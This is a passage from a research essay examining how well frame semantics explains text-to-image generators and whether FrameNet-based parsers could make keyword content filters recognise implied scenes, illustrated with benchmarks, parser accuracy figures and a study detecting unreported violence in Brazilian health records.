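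The researchers also had language models write definitions from the frames' names alone. Llama did about as well with GPT-4o's definitions (80%) as with FrameNet's. GPT-4o's definitions evidently captured what each frame covers, though the model may have seen FrameNet in training.

Llama did much worse on objects. Given the names of 938 objects without a surrounding sentence, it chose the correct frame for each object's typical use 25.6% of the time, and 49.6% after the training on FrameNet. This may be the more relevant result, because picture prompts consist largely of object names. But people might also disagree about which single frame best represents a candle, and a prompt usually gives each object some context.

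Newer models do better at telling apart the frames of a single verb. *FrameBench* (Yano and Sasano, 2026) contrasts "He left the bank after talking with a friend" with "He left the bank at the age of sixty". Readers understand from the second sentence that he had worked there, although it mentions no job. In the test, a model is given two sentences with the same verb and must choose which of them describes, for example, someone quitting a job, or answer "both" or "neither". In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% and GPT-5 99.1%. The three human annotators averaged 96.3%, which may overstate their accuracy because the test includes only items that at least two of them had answered correctly.

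The models that developers use as encoders are usually smaller, and an encoder processes the prompt without first writing out any reasoning. The scores of the Qwen3 models without reasoning are therefore a better guide. Zeng and colleagues tried models from both of these families as image encoders:

| Approximate size (parameters) | Text-only Qwen3 | Qwen3-VL, also trained on pictures |
|---|---|---|
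| 2 billion | 53.5% | 71.4% |
| 4 billion | 84.6% | 89.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.1% | 94.3% |
| 32 billion | 92.5% | 95.7% |

Reasoning raised the smallest text-only model's score from 53.5% to 77.8%. A language model used only as an encoder therefore lacks some of what it could work out about a situation by reasoning. Training on pictures may have helped the models in the right-hand column, but Yano and Sasano warn that the two families differ in other ways too.

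Finding the roles is a separate task from finding the frame. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (2025) tested whether language models could mark the phrases that fill a frame's roles. Small models were competitive with large ones after training for the task, but all still struggled with kinds of text the training hadn't covered.

These sentence tests all start from a word that evokes a frame, so a model could score 100% on them without recognising that Julia is at a party.

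### Rewriting the prompt

Many image services also instruct a language model to expand the user's prompt into a longer description, which they then pass to the encoder.

Zeng and colleagues explain that rewriting helps because it makes a short prompt more like the text the generator learned from. They trained their generators on captions from a language model told to "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." Training on long captions produced better generators than training on short ones, but those generators did worse on short prompts.

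A language model that expands a prompt has to fill in details that the user left out, just as VigNet's designers had to decide where John washes his apple. Given the sentence about John, the model might well add a kitchen sink and running water. Given "Children in paper hats cheer as a girl blows out the candles on a cake", it might write that the children are at a birthday party. The model would then have invoked the frame and named it in the prompt, and a keyword filter that checked the rewritten text would catch what it had missed in the original.

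Rewriting a prompt could also avoid an encoder's trouble with negation. A request for an office with no birthday decorations could become a description of bare walls and tidy desks, which contains no negation.

Rewriting may do either of these things more or less often, depending on the language model and its instructions. For example, ChatGPT removed some names when it rewrote prompts for DALL·E 3. Researchers have mostly judged rewriting by whether it improves the pictures, which doesn't show whether the rewritten prompts name scenes that users only implied.

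### What the generator uses

A vector can contain information that never affects the picture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained 27 generators with the same design and the same 46 million pictures, changing only the text encoder or the way they extracted its vectors. GPT-4o then scored how well each generator's pictures matched 1,600 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompts carried labels for the skills they required, such as drawing an action or respecting a negation:

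| Encoder | Layers used | All prompts | Actions | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | last | 0.622 | 0.655 | 0.480 |
| T5-XXL | last | 0.741 | 0.782 | 0.599 |
| Mistral-7B | last | 0.675 | 0.711 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B | average of all | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.630 |
| bge-Gemma2 | average of all | 0.789 | 0.821 | 0.712 |

Mistral-7B is a general language model, and bge-Gemma2 is one that its developers trained further to produce embeddings. CLIP came last, as expected from the matching tests, but it is also less than a tenth of the size of T5-XXL.

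The language model and the prompts were the same in both Mistral rows, but the generator did worse than the one with T5 when it received only the last layer, and better when it received an average of all the layers. Mistral had therefore computed useful information about the prompts that the generator could not use when it received the last layer alone.

A language model had rewritten the test prompts before the encoders received them, so the scores partly reflect the rewriting. Wang and colleagues found that the setting for how strictly a generator follows the prompt could matter more than the choice of encoder, and they kept that setting the same for every generator.

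Developers haven't settled on one way to pass the text vectors to the generator. Qwen-Image uses only the last layer of its language model, despite Wang and colleagues' result, and is still among the leading open models. Its design is newer, so their finding may not apply to it. In *Instella-T2I* (2025), each layer of the generator receives text vectors from the matching layer of the language model.

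The connection between the encoder and the generator also matters. Zeng and colleagues joined the same encoder to a generator in three ways and measured how well the pictures followed detailed prompts. Cross-attention scored 84.7 out of 100, the single-stream design 85.9 and the dual-stream design 86.8. They also found that a larger encoder didn't always give better pictures, and that enlarging the small network between encoder and generator could help more than adding a second encoder.

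Of these systems, only WordsEye worked with frames in Fillmore's sense, and it put everything it found into the picture. CLIP is the least frame-like, because it captures which things a prompt mentions much better than what they do to one another. That is a serious weakness when a scene depends on roles, such as whether a man is handing cash to a shop assistant or taking it from her.

CLIP's weakness may hardly matter for the girl with the candles, because the props in her prompt suggest a party in any order. CLIP learned from pictures and their captions, and many captions of birthday pictures presumably don't name the occasion. A bag of concepts could therefore lead a generator to a scene that WordsEye, with its explicit frames, would have missed. But this relies on association, much as similarity scores do, so the generator might also add a party to the café table.

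T5 and the large language models come closer to representing frames. Their vectors reflect grammar, and the language models can identify which frame a verb evokes. But most of the evidence for frame knowledge comes from language models' answers to questions, and an image generator receives only the model's vectors. To show that a frame affects the picture, researchers would have to find the part of the vectors that encodes it, change only that part, and see whether the scene changes.

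## Where do the pictures depart from what the linguistic account predicts?

Frame semantics describes what a reader pictures, which can differ from what an image generator draws. Li, Wang and colleagues observe in *Easier Painting Than Thinking* that a prompt specifies what a picture must show and also implies other things. A generator that understood prompts as people do would draw both. Real generators sometimes leave out what any reader would infer, and they also draw things that nothing in the prompt suggests.

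### What generators leave out

*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) gives an early example, the caption "An old man is talking to his parents". Understanding the word "parents" requires knowing that parents are older than their children, but none of the pictures showed the man with two even older people.

Two benchmarks from 2024 differed widely on how common such failures were. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested six generators on ImplicitBench, whose prompts hint at a target without naming it. GPT-4 wrote more than 200 of them, each describing a well-known landmark, food, logo or similar thing. The prompt for the Eiffel Tower mentions an iron lattice tower in France and the romance of Paris. The generators drew the right thing between 82% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and 89% (DALL·E 3) of the time, but only 36% to 61% of the time for logos. When users' prompts contained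 no listed unsafe word, automatic detectors flagged 13% to 33% of the resulting pictures, depending on the generator.

*Commonsense-T2I Challenge* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2024) tested image generators on 150 pairs of prompts that differ slightly in wording but should produce clearly different pictures, such as "a lightbulb without electricity" and "a lightbulb with electricity". A generator gets credit only if both pictures are right, so one that always draws a glowing bulb scores nothing on that pair. DALL·E 3 scored 48.9% and Stable Diffusion XL 24.9%. When the researchers told DALL·E 3 not to rewrite the prompts first, its score fell to 34%.

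The stricter scoring accounts for only part of the gap between the two benchmarks. Even if every failed pair included one correct picture, DALL·E 3 would have got about 74% of the individual pictures right and Stable Diffusion XL about 62%, compared with 89% and 84% on ImplicitBench. A likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the details in an ImplicitBench prompt all suggest the same target. A generator that only associates iron lattice, France and Paris with the Eiffel Tower will still draw the Eiffel Tower. With the unlit bulb, association would lead the generator to draw a lit one, because most pictures of lightbulbs presumably show them glowing. The generator has to infer what a lack of electricity does to a bulb, and CLIP's trouble with negation probably makes this harder.

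### How newer generators do

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, collected 1,000 prompts about culture, time, space and natural science that avoid naming the target where possible, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o rated each picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the intended meaning (*C*), realism (*R*) and aesthetic quality (*A*). The overall score is:

WiScore = (0.7*C* + 0.2*R* + 0.1*A*) / 2

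A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong thing therefore scores 0.3, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the pictures were right.

GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to say directly what the picture should show. A prompt about the plant people often give on Mother's Day became "Carnation". The table shows scores for some of the generators, including BAGEL, an open model that can both interpret and draw pictures, and DeepGen 1.0, a newer model from 2026.

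| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| BAGEL | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| BAGEL, reasoning in words first | 0.70 | – |
| Qwen-Image | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| DeepGen 1.0 | 0.73 | – |

Newer generators are clearly better at finding the unnamed target, but Qwen-Image's score still rose by 0.26 when the prompt stated the target. BAGEL scored almost as well when it reasoned first as when GPT-4o rewrote the prompt, which Niu and colleagues interpret as a sign that reasoning and rewriting have partly the same effect. Two other judge models gave Qwen-Image 0.50 and 0.57 for the original prompts, so the exact scores depend on the judge, but the ranking of the generators hardly changed.

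Other benchmarks test the consequences of a situation. *R2I-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) gives the example of a bitten apple left out for more than a week. *Beyond Words and Pixels* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 prompts. One describes a wet umbrella standing open on a wooden floor, and a correct picture should include a puddle. Of the 17 generators tested, ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 did best, with 6.46 out of 10, followed by Google's Nano Banana with 6.35. DALL·E 3 scored 5.82, and the weakest model scored 3.47. On prompts about cause and time, reasoning before generating the image raised BAGEL's score from 3.95 to 5.03.

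The most recent of these tests, *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), compared ten generators on prompts that require factual knowledge. A picture passed only if it got every required fact right. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first. The generators were generally better at drawing the right objects than at showing the right relations between them, which fits the earlier findings about text encoders.

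### Failing to infer and failing to draw

A wrong picture can mean that the system didn't infer what the prompt implied, or that it did but the generator couldn't draw it. Researchers can partly distinguish these two causes by stating the implied content in the prompt and generating the picture again.

When Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 prompts, the share of pictures that passed rose from 27% to 41%. Among prompts that required the generator to recall an unstated fact, the share rose from 33% to 67%. The team calls the result preliminary because the rewriting also changed how many instructions the generator had to follow.

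Niu and colleagues found that rewriting resolved 40% of the prompts that generators had originally struggled with. The figure was 57% for prompts about culture but only 15% for those about physics. Recognising a birthday party takes cultural knowledge, so the culture figure is the better guide to similar scenes that a prompt doesn't name. It suggests that a generator can often draw such a scene once something else has identified it.

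*T2I-ReasonBench* (2025), a study of 16 generators, found that many misunderstood prompts with an implied meaning. It also found that even when a model's text component could reason correctly, the picture often didn't reflect that reasoning. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) likewise reports that a generator can fail even when an expanded prompt states the correct inference.

### Why better inference weakens a word list

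A simple formula shows how a better generator makes the same misses more harmful. Let *m* be the filter's miss rate on prompts that imply a forbidden scene and *c* the share of the missed prompts for which the generator draws the scene. Without an image checker, the share of these prompts that produce a forbidden picture is:

*m* × *c*

As an invented example, suppose a word list misses 90% of the prompts that imply a birthday party. If the generator completes 30% of those scenes, 27% of the prompts produce a forbidden picture. If a newer generator completes 80%, the figure rises to 72% with the same word list.

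This applies less to props-only misses. If a generator draws the girl, the candles, the cake and the children in paper hats as the prompt describes them, it has drawn a birthday party without inferring anything. Viewers can infer the occasion themselves, as Kotaku thought they had with the September 11 pictures. Better inference matters more when the prompt leaves out part of what the company forbids. For example, the picture of the grandmother baking for the village fair breaks a ban on pictures of cakes only if the generator adds a cake.

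Whether a keyword filter can catch an inference also depends on where the model makes it. The filter could check BAGEL's written reasoning or a rewritten prompt, but an inference that exists only in the vectors adds no words to check. If a company checks only what the user typed, its filter misses the inference in either case.

### Details that come from the training data

Generators also add details that the prompt neither mentions nor implies. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 720,000 pictures from 12 generators. The researchers chose 100 everyday things, such as cookies and suitcases, and wrote three ordinary and three unusual prompts for each. One unusual prompt put a cookie in a volcano crater. No prompt specified the details under study, such as the cookie's shape.

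GPT-4o then answered questions about each picture, and the researchers calculated how varied the answers were:

*Ĥ* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*) / log₂ *n*

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of pictures with a particular answer *v*, such as "round", and *n* is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If the only possible shapes were round and square, and 98 of 100 cookies were round, the score would be 0.14.

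The generators' average scores ranged from 0.64 for some early versions of Stable Diffusion to 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. Depending on the generator, 39% to 56% of the details had the same answer in at least 80% of the pictures. For example, 98% of the cookies were round. When asked for "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara.

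*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls such additions "attribute hallucination", such as a wedding cake that always comes out tall, tiered and white. The term is a little harsh, because a picture of a cake has to show some shape and colour. Readers have defaults too, and many would probably picture a cookie as round. Frame semantics allows for these defaults, but it also predicts that readers will accept exceptions. The generators depart from the theory when they keep repeating one version of a detail that the prompt leaves open.

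To find out where the defaults came from, Rassin and colleagues compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with LAION, the collection of captioned web pictures used to train them. They selected captions that mentioned a thing but not the detail in question, and gave those captions to the generators. How often each variant of the detail appeared in the generated pictures correlated closely with how often it appeared in the training pictures (0.73 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). For new prompts, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.72.

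This is good evidence that the older generators learned their defaults from the training pictures. It doesn't explain why later generators vary less, because they differ in both training data and design. Larger models tended to vary less, but with only 12 models, the researchers don't claim that size was the cause.

Han and colleagues also point to captions to explain why generators leave things out. A caption such as "a wet umbrella on the floor" doesn't mention the puddle, so the generator has no explicit link to learn from. But the cookie results suggest that an omission in the caption isn't enough to cause the problem, since generators learn that cookies are round from pictures whose captions don't mention the shape. If most photographs of wet umbrellas showed puddles, a generator could presumably learn about puddles the same way. It may leave them out because few training pictures show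 a puddle under a wet umbrella.

A default can even override the prompt. *LumiCtrl* (2025) tested generators with prompts for 20 objects in four kinds of light, including the warm light of a tungsten bulb. The pictures stayed close to ordinary daylight whatever light the prompt requested. The paper attributes this to the text encoders, because the four CLIP-based encoders it tested did not associate "tungsten" with "warm light".

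Understanding the prompt can't prevent problems caused by the generator's defaults. Suppose most training pictures of children in paper hats come from birthday parties. A prompt for "a boy in a paper hat" might then produce balloons and a cake, although few readers would have pictured them. The generator added the party without the prompt leading readers to it, so this is not an unnamed scene. A frame-aware filter would be right to allow the prompt, but the service would still have produced a forbidden picture.

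### Look-alikes and unknown words

Two things can look alike without sharing a frame. Cotton wool belongs to the frames of first aid and make-up, and snow to the frame of winter weather, but in a picture, cotton wool spread over the roofs of a model village could easily pass for snow. If a company banned pictures of snow, it would have no linguistic reason to include "cotton wool" in a keyword list or a dictionary of the snow frame.

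In such a case, the generator may have followed the prompt perfectly. The resemblance is in the picture, and a viewer who takes the cotton wool for snow may then invoke a whole winter scene. Frame semantics can help explain how the viewer gets from snow to the winter scene, but not why cotton wool looks like snow. Filters seem to struggle with resemblance too, since the prompt classifiers in the *Adversarial Nibbler* study missed most of the unsafe prompts that relied on it.

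A generator always produces a picture, even when the prompt contains words it hasn't learned, whereas a reader can ask what a word means or admit to having no picture in mind. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed more than 750,000 pictures from the image service Midjourney and found that unrelated prompts, including some with terms the model hadn't learned, could lead to nearly the same "default image". Researchers have also found that some strings that aren't words in any language steer the picture towards particular content.

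### What survives of the explanation

Fillmore's theory is about how people understand language, so a defender could fairly reply that none of these pictures count against it. If a generator draws a glowing bulb when the prompt says there is no electricity, anyone reading the prompt still knows that the bulb should be dark.

The reply protects the theory but limits what it can explain about filters. Frame semantics can still explain much of why a reader recognises a party in a prompt that doesn't mention one, and perhaps why a viewer recognises one in a picture of its props, but it can't predict what the generator will draw. Both people's interpretation and the generator's output matter for a rule about pictures, such as Microsoft's ban on depicting terrorism. Frame analysis could identify prompts that a person would consider requests for the forbidden scene, but it couldn't estimate how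 many forbidden pictures would result.

Frames may still influence generators indirectly, through the people who write captions. Rassin and colleagues connect their results to "reporting bias", the tendency to leave out details that seem obvious or typical. The captioned photograph usually still shows those details, so a generator can learn to draw some of what a reader would fill in, even if it has no representation of a frame.

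This would explain why generators do well when the implied content is typical, as with the Eiffel Tower, and worse when it is unusual, as with the unlit bulb. It would also explain why they add typical details that nobody asked for. The idea fits the benchmark results, but no benchmark tests it directly. A direct test would ask readers what they infer from a set of prompts, measure how common each inferred detail is in the training pictures, and check whether the readers' inferences or the frequencies better predict what the generator draws.

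The table compares the theory's predictions with the pictures. Of the causes in the last column, training-data defaults have the strongest evidence, because Rassin and colleagues compared the output directly with the training pictures. The causes given for look-alikes and non-word strings are the most speculative.

| Phenomenon | What frame semantics predicts | What generators do | Component that explains the difference |
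|---|---|---|---|
| Several clues to one familiar thing, such as the Eiffel Tower | Readers who know the thing invoke it | Usually draw it, though logos are harder | Little difference to explain, as learned associations are often enough |
| An unusual consequence, such as an unlit bulb | Readers infer it from what they know of the situation | Often draw the usual version, though newer models do better | The text encoder or language model, and sometimes the diffusion model |
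| Props that together make up a scene | Readers invoke the scene | Can draw the scene just by drawing the props | None, as viewers can supply the occasion |
| A detail the prompt leaves open, such as a cookie's shape | Readers may picture a typical case but accept others | Often repeat one version | The training data |
| A technical term for light, such as "tungsten" | Readers who know the term picture warm light | Tend to draw daylight | The text encoder |
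| Look-alikes, such as cotton wool and snow | No link, because the frames are unrelated | May draw the object correctly, but it resembles the other | None, as the likeness is in the picture and the viewer's perception |
| Unknown words | The word evokes nothing for the reader | Draw something anyway, sometimes a recurring default image | The generator's design, which always produces a picture |
| Strings that are not words | No lexical unit, so no evoked frame | Sometimes draw particular content | Probably the text encoder, which gives every string a vector |

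## Can a frame dictionary and a parser make a word filter aware of scenes?

A word filter could become partly aware of scenes if a service replaced its list of forbidden words with a list of forbidden situations, using FrameNet as the dictionary and a *frame parser*, a program that labels the frames and roles in a text. The filter could then catch many words that a keyword list leaves out and tell a birthday party from a political party. But it would still need a word that evokes the forbidden frame, so it would miss a prompt that mentions only props unless someone added a separate rule for them. The best evidence on how well it might work comes from tests of parsers on ordinary sentences and from a project to find signs of violence in health records.

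### The filter, step by step

FrameNet has a frame called Social_event. PreMOn's *Social_event*, an entry in an online database that republishes FrameNet's frames, gives the example "Sue threw a party for Bob's birthday". A filter for the birthday ban could process this sentence in four steps:

1. Find the words that evoke a frame. The important one here is "party".
2. Choose the frame for each of these words. "Party" can refer to a celebration or a political organisation, and the rest of the sentence favours the celebration.
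3. Label the phrases that fill the frame's roles. Sue is the Host, and Bob's birthday is the Occasion.
4. Apply the policy, which blocks any Social_event whose Occasion is a birthday.

In symbols, the parser turns a prompt *p* into a set *A*(*p*) of labelled frames. Each item in the set has the form (*w*, *f*, *r*), where *w* is the word, *f* is the frame it evokes, and *r* lists the phrase that fills each role. If the policy forbids the frame *f*\* whenever its roles meet a condition *C*, the rule is:

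block *p* if and only if some (*w*, *f*, *r*) in *A*(*p*) has *f* = *f*\* and *C*(*r*) is true

A keyword filter checks only *w*. The condition *C* lets the frame-parsing filter pass harmless prompts. "A rack of birthday cards in a shop" contains "birthday" but describes no social event, so this policy would let it through. A company that objected only to children's parties could add the condition that the Honoree, the person the guests are celebrating, is a child.

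### What FrameNet has on birthdays

Social_event covers much more than birthday parties. Its definition also has an example about hosting the Olympic Games, and PreMOn's *celebration.02* links the noun "celebration" to the same frame. A company that banned the whole frame would block the Olympics along with birthdays, so its policy has to depend on the Occasion.

Someone then has to decide which phrases count as a birthday. "Bob's birthday" is easy to match, but "Bob turning sixty" doesn't contain the word. The company would need a small word list for the Occasion role. Checking the list against that role is better than checking it against the whole prompt, because "birthday" would count only when it was the reason for an event. But the list could have the same gaps as before.

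Some prompts also name the occasion but not the event. "Friends singing to a boy at his fifth birthday" doesn't mention a party or a celebration, so the filter would catch it only if the dictionary treated "birthday" as evoking a celebration. But the rack of birthday cards would then evoke one too, and the policy would need another condition, such as the presence of someone celebrating.

A company would therefore probably have to write its own birthday frame. *Frame Semantic Patterns for Identifying Underreporting of Notifiable Events in Healthcare* (Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues, 2025) describes how FrameNet Brasil, a sister project for Brazilian Portuguese, prepared 83 frames and more than 4,500 lexical units to cover health care and violence. Of the 48 frames for violence, 42 already existed, but the team had to create 17 of the 35 for health care. The work needed to build a frame-parsing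 filter thus depends a great deal on how well FrameNet already covers the forbidden subject.

### Three versions of the birthday filter

Suppose the company writes a birthday frame with "birthday" and "sweet sixteen" among its lexical units. It can try this dictionary on the eight test prompts, four of which describe parties, before it adds a parser.

To catch the sentence about Julia, it also needs a list of props. A database of general knowledge could supply some of them. ConceptNet's *birthday party*, for example, links the party to cake and lists balloons among the things found there. Let the finished list contain cake, candles, presents, paper hats and balloons. If *u*(*p*) is the number of the frame's lexical units in the prompt and *n*(*p*) is the number of different props, the rule is:

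block *p* if and only if *u*(*p*) ≥ 1 or *n*(*p*) ≥ *k*

The company chooses the threshold *k*. The first row of the table leaves out the rule for props, and the other two rows set *k* to 2 and 3.

| Filter | Parties caught (of 4) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| The frame's words | 3 | 1 |
| The frame's words, or any two props | 4 | 2 |
| The frame's words, or any three props | 4 | 1 |

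Matching the frame's words alone works no better than a keyword list with "sweet sixteen" added. All three versions block the prompt for a rack of birthday cards because none checks what role the birthday plays.

With a threshold of two, the filter catches Julia's party but also blocks the café table, which has a cake and a candle. With a threshold of three, it allows the café table and still catches Julia's party, because her sentence mentions presents, candles and cake.

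That looks like the best of the three, but only because the test is so small. "A grandfather blowing out the candles on his cake" describes a birthday but has the same two props as the café table, so no threshold can separate them. "A shop window full of balloons, paper hats and candles" has three props but describes no party. Raising *k* can only unblock prompts and lowering it can only block more, so no change to *k* can both catch another party and spare another harmless prompt.

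A parser could help here because the grandfather's prompt differs from the café's in what happens to the candles. A policy could block any prompt that includes a cake and someone blowing out candles. It would block the prompts about the grandfather, Julia and the girl among the children in paper hats, and allow the café's. But somebody has to think of the rule, and it would miss a party where the guests were opening presents under balloons. The company would need a similar rule for every typical moment of every scene it wanted to ban.

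### How accurate are frame parsers?

Researchers usually score parsers by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of the parser's labels that are right, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Fiumanò, Lazzari and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual FrameNet Corpus*, trained an existing parser, LOME, on texts in ten languages. On English, it found the frame-evoking words and chose their frames with an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.775 for the best earlier system they list. Its F1 for roles was about 0.68, which includes the effect of choosing the wrong frame. Its recall was 84% for frames and 70.5% for roles, with some credit for near misses.

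These errors compound when a rule depends on several labels. The two recall figures imply that the parser found about 84% of the roles in the frames it had recognised. If the errors were independent, a rule that needs one frame and two roles would work in about 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 59% of cases. The errors probably cluster in difficult sentences, which would make the true figure somewhat higher. Even so, the filter could miss a large share of the prompts that do use the forbidden frame's words.

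Language models do well when they are given part of the answer. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* reports an F1 of 0.794 for role labelling by Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 after training on FrameNet's texts. The best comparable earlier system scored 0.755. In these tests, the models were given both the frame and the word that evoked it. Chundru and colleagues also marked the relevant word when they tested models on choosing frames.

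Role labelling is harder on unfamiliar text. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, scored 0.785 on the standard test but only 0.515 on roles that were missing from its training data. On a separate collection of sentences with slang and poor grammar, it scored 0.533, while SEMAFOR, one of the earliest frame parsers, scored 0.570. Some of the reference labels in that collection looked wrong, so the true gap may be smaller. Picture prompts are often strings of loosely connected phrases, so this collection is probably a better guide to them than the standard test.

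A company might need only a few frames, which makes the task easier. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing*, Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever (2025) gave language models definitions and examples for six frames connected with violence, without further training. DeepSeek Chat found the right words and frames with an F1 of 94.3%. DeepSeek Reasoner labelled the roles with an F1 of 77.4% when given the correct frames and 74.9% when using frames it had found itself.

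The 94.3% is weak evidence of how often the filter would block harmless prompts. The 100 test sentences were FrameNet's own examples for the six frames, so each contained a word for violence, and none were harmless. In a separate experiment on the Killing frame, the models' best F1 was 83.3% for the victim, 71.4% for the killer and 50% for the instrument, so a policy that depended on the weapon would be much less reliable than one that depended on the victim.

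Garat and colleagues also tested how much the FrameNet material helped. DeepSeek Reasoner scored 92.6% at finding the words and frames without any FrameNet definitions or examples, and at best 93.5% with them. The material raised its score for roles much more, from 41.3% to 77.4%. A strong language model may therefore need the dictionary mainly to learn how FrameNet labels roles, since it already recognises the violence.

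Results from Yano and Sasano also suggest that many errors in naming frames may be disagreements about labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly perfect at telling apart the frames of a single verb, but scored only 84.0% and 82.5% when naming the FrameNet frame for a word. One of the hardest items in the first test contrasts christening a boat "the Sea Breeze" with christening it with champagne. FrameNet treats the first as giving a name and the second as a rite. Asked which sentence described a ceremonial rite, even the largest open models in the comparison chose both, and many people might do the same. A company could avoid some of these problems by writing a policy that covers several neighbouring frames.

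### Gaps in the dictionary

A parser has little training data for frames that have few examples in FrameNet. According to Ruppenhofer and colleagues, FrameNet had fully annotated little more than half of its lexical units by 2016. In the ten-language collection that Fiumanò and colleagues assembled, 151 of FrameNet's 1,221 frames never occur, and the Explosion frame occurs once. The most common frame in the English part is Weapon, with 842 examples. A parser trained on these texts has many examples of weapons to learn from and almost none of explosions, though a company that bans violent pictures would care about both.

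The gaps are wider in other languages. The table gives F1 scores from Fiumanò and colleagues for LOME after training on English alone and on all ten languages.

| Language | Different frames in the texts | Frames, English training only | Frames, ten-language training | Roles, ten-language training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 788 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| German | 230 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
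| French | 51 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 519 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Chinese | 584 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Swedish | 954 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

German and French probably score higher than English because their texts use far fewer frames, which leaves the parser fewer ways to go wrong. The English-only scores may also understate the parser's accuracy. In German, it found 85% of the labelled frames, but only 22% of its labels counted as correct. The German texts have about 1.3 labelled frames per sentence and the English ones 5.4, so the parser was probably marked wrong for frames that were present but unlabelled.

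That doesn't explain the Swedish result, since the English-only parser found just 26% of the labelled frames. When Fiumanò and colleagues trained LOME only on the other nine languages, its F1 for Swedish frames was 0.29. That score is a rough guide to what a company could expect in a language for which it has no annotated texts. The collection includes no African or Middle Eastern languages.

### Frames and harm

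Opposites often share a frame, so a longer dictionary would not make frames match a content policy. FrameNet's Legality frame, as Boas and colleagues list it, contains both "legal" and "illegal". A company that wanted to ban pictures of illegal acts would therefore have to choose individual words within the frame, much as it does when writing a keyword list.

FrameNet's annotation rule excludes anything with no grammatical connection to the word that evokes the frame, so a parser trained on these labels learns to ignore the rest of the text. In a prompt like "a boy, paper crown, balloons, cake on the table", few of the phrases are grammatically connected, so the parser would have few roles to label. FrameNet Brasil relaxed the rule for some health records, where doctors and nurses often ignore punctuation and sentences may run long. Other projects could do the same, but they would have to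 annotate new texts.

### Violence that health records do not name

The health records provide the best test of whether frames can reveal harm that a text doesn't name. Brazilian law requires health workers to report violence against patients, but many cases go unreported. Dutra and colleagues searched 21 million sentences from primary-care records in the city of Recife for signs of gender-based violence.

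They wrote patterns that combine a frame with what fills its roles. In one example, a patient reports that her husband hits her when he gets angry. "Hits" evokes the Cause_harm frame, with the husband as the Agent, and "husband" evokes a frame for personal relationships. The pattern for violence by a relative or acquaintance requires both. The sentence doesn't contain "violence" or "abuse", so a search for those words would miss it. A search for "hit" alone would also return patients who had hit their heads.

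The team began with 19 patterns. It dropped six because they had fewer than 30 matches and five because they produced too many false alarms. Six trained annotators then checked 4,186 sentences that matched the remaining eight. Precision was 0.600 when a sentence had to report the exact kind of violence the pattern was meant to find, and 0.726 when any relevant report of violence counted. By the stricter measure, precision ranged from 0.888 for the general pattern of violence by a relative or acquaintance to 0.362 for physical violence by such a person. The physical pattern often matched verbs such as "curse" and "despise", because the parser had put them in the Cause_harm frame.

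These results show that frame patterns can find descriptions of violence in untidy text, but the team didn't measure recall, so it is unknown how many descriptions the patterns missed. It is also unclear how much the parser contributed, because the team didn't compare the patterns with a simpler search, such as one for sentences containing both "husband" and "hit".

The patterns worked badly for psychological violence, and the team kept none of the three it had written. However, the annotators found 110 cases of psychological violence while checking the errors of the physical-violence pattern. Threats appeared in 33 of these, but only about half of the 33 had a word for a threat or danger. In the others, a verb such as "say" introduced what the person had threatened to do, and the reader had to infer the threat. Another 22 cases involved fear, and about a third of them had no word for it.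 The cases with no word for the threat or fear are cases of invoking, which the dictionary couldn't handle.

Speed, at least, would not be an obstacle. Labelling the 21 million sentences took 62 hours on one graphics processor, or about 94 sentences a second.

### Frames as clues

A filter can also use frames as clues, with a trained model that weights each one. Dutra, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating FrameNet-Based Semantic Modeling for Gender-Based Violence Detection in Clinical Records*, tried this with 801 records, 167 of which were linked to violence by a diagnostic code or an official report. They trained one classifier on the frames, roles and lexical units in the written notes, and another on structured data such as age, race and the location of the clinic. The first had an F1 of 0.772 and the second 0.461. Combining both kinds of data gave 0.771.

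The team didn't train a classifier on the plain words of the notes, so it's unclear how much of the 0.31 gap, if any, comes from frames rather than from simply reading the notes. The task was also easier than real use would be. Most of the non-violent records had diagnoses with little connection to violence, such as COVID-19, so the classifier could have done fairly well by recognising medical topics. The team made the task somewhat harder by adding ambiguous cases that two specialists had reviewed.

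The classifier's most influential clues came mostly from health care, including frames for medical conditions and medicines, while others came from frames for fear and personal relationships. Only one was a frame from the violence domain. This suggests that a record can show signs of violence without containing a word that evokes it, much as cake and candles can suggest a birthday. But words about pregnancy also ranked high, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a greater risk of violence or just which patients came to the clinics. An image filter that learned a similar association might block harmless pictures of pregnant women.

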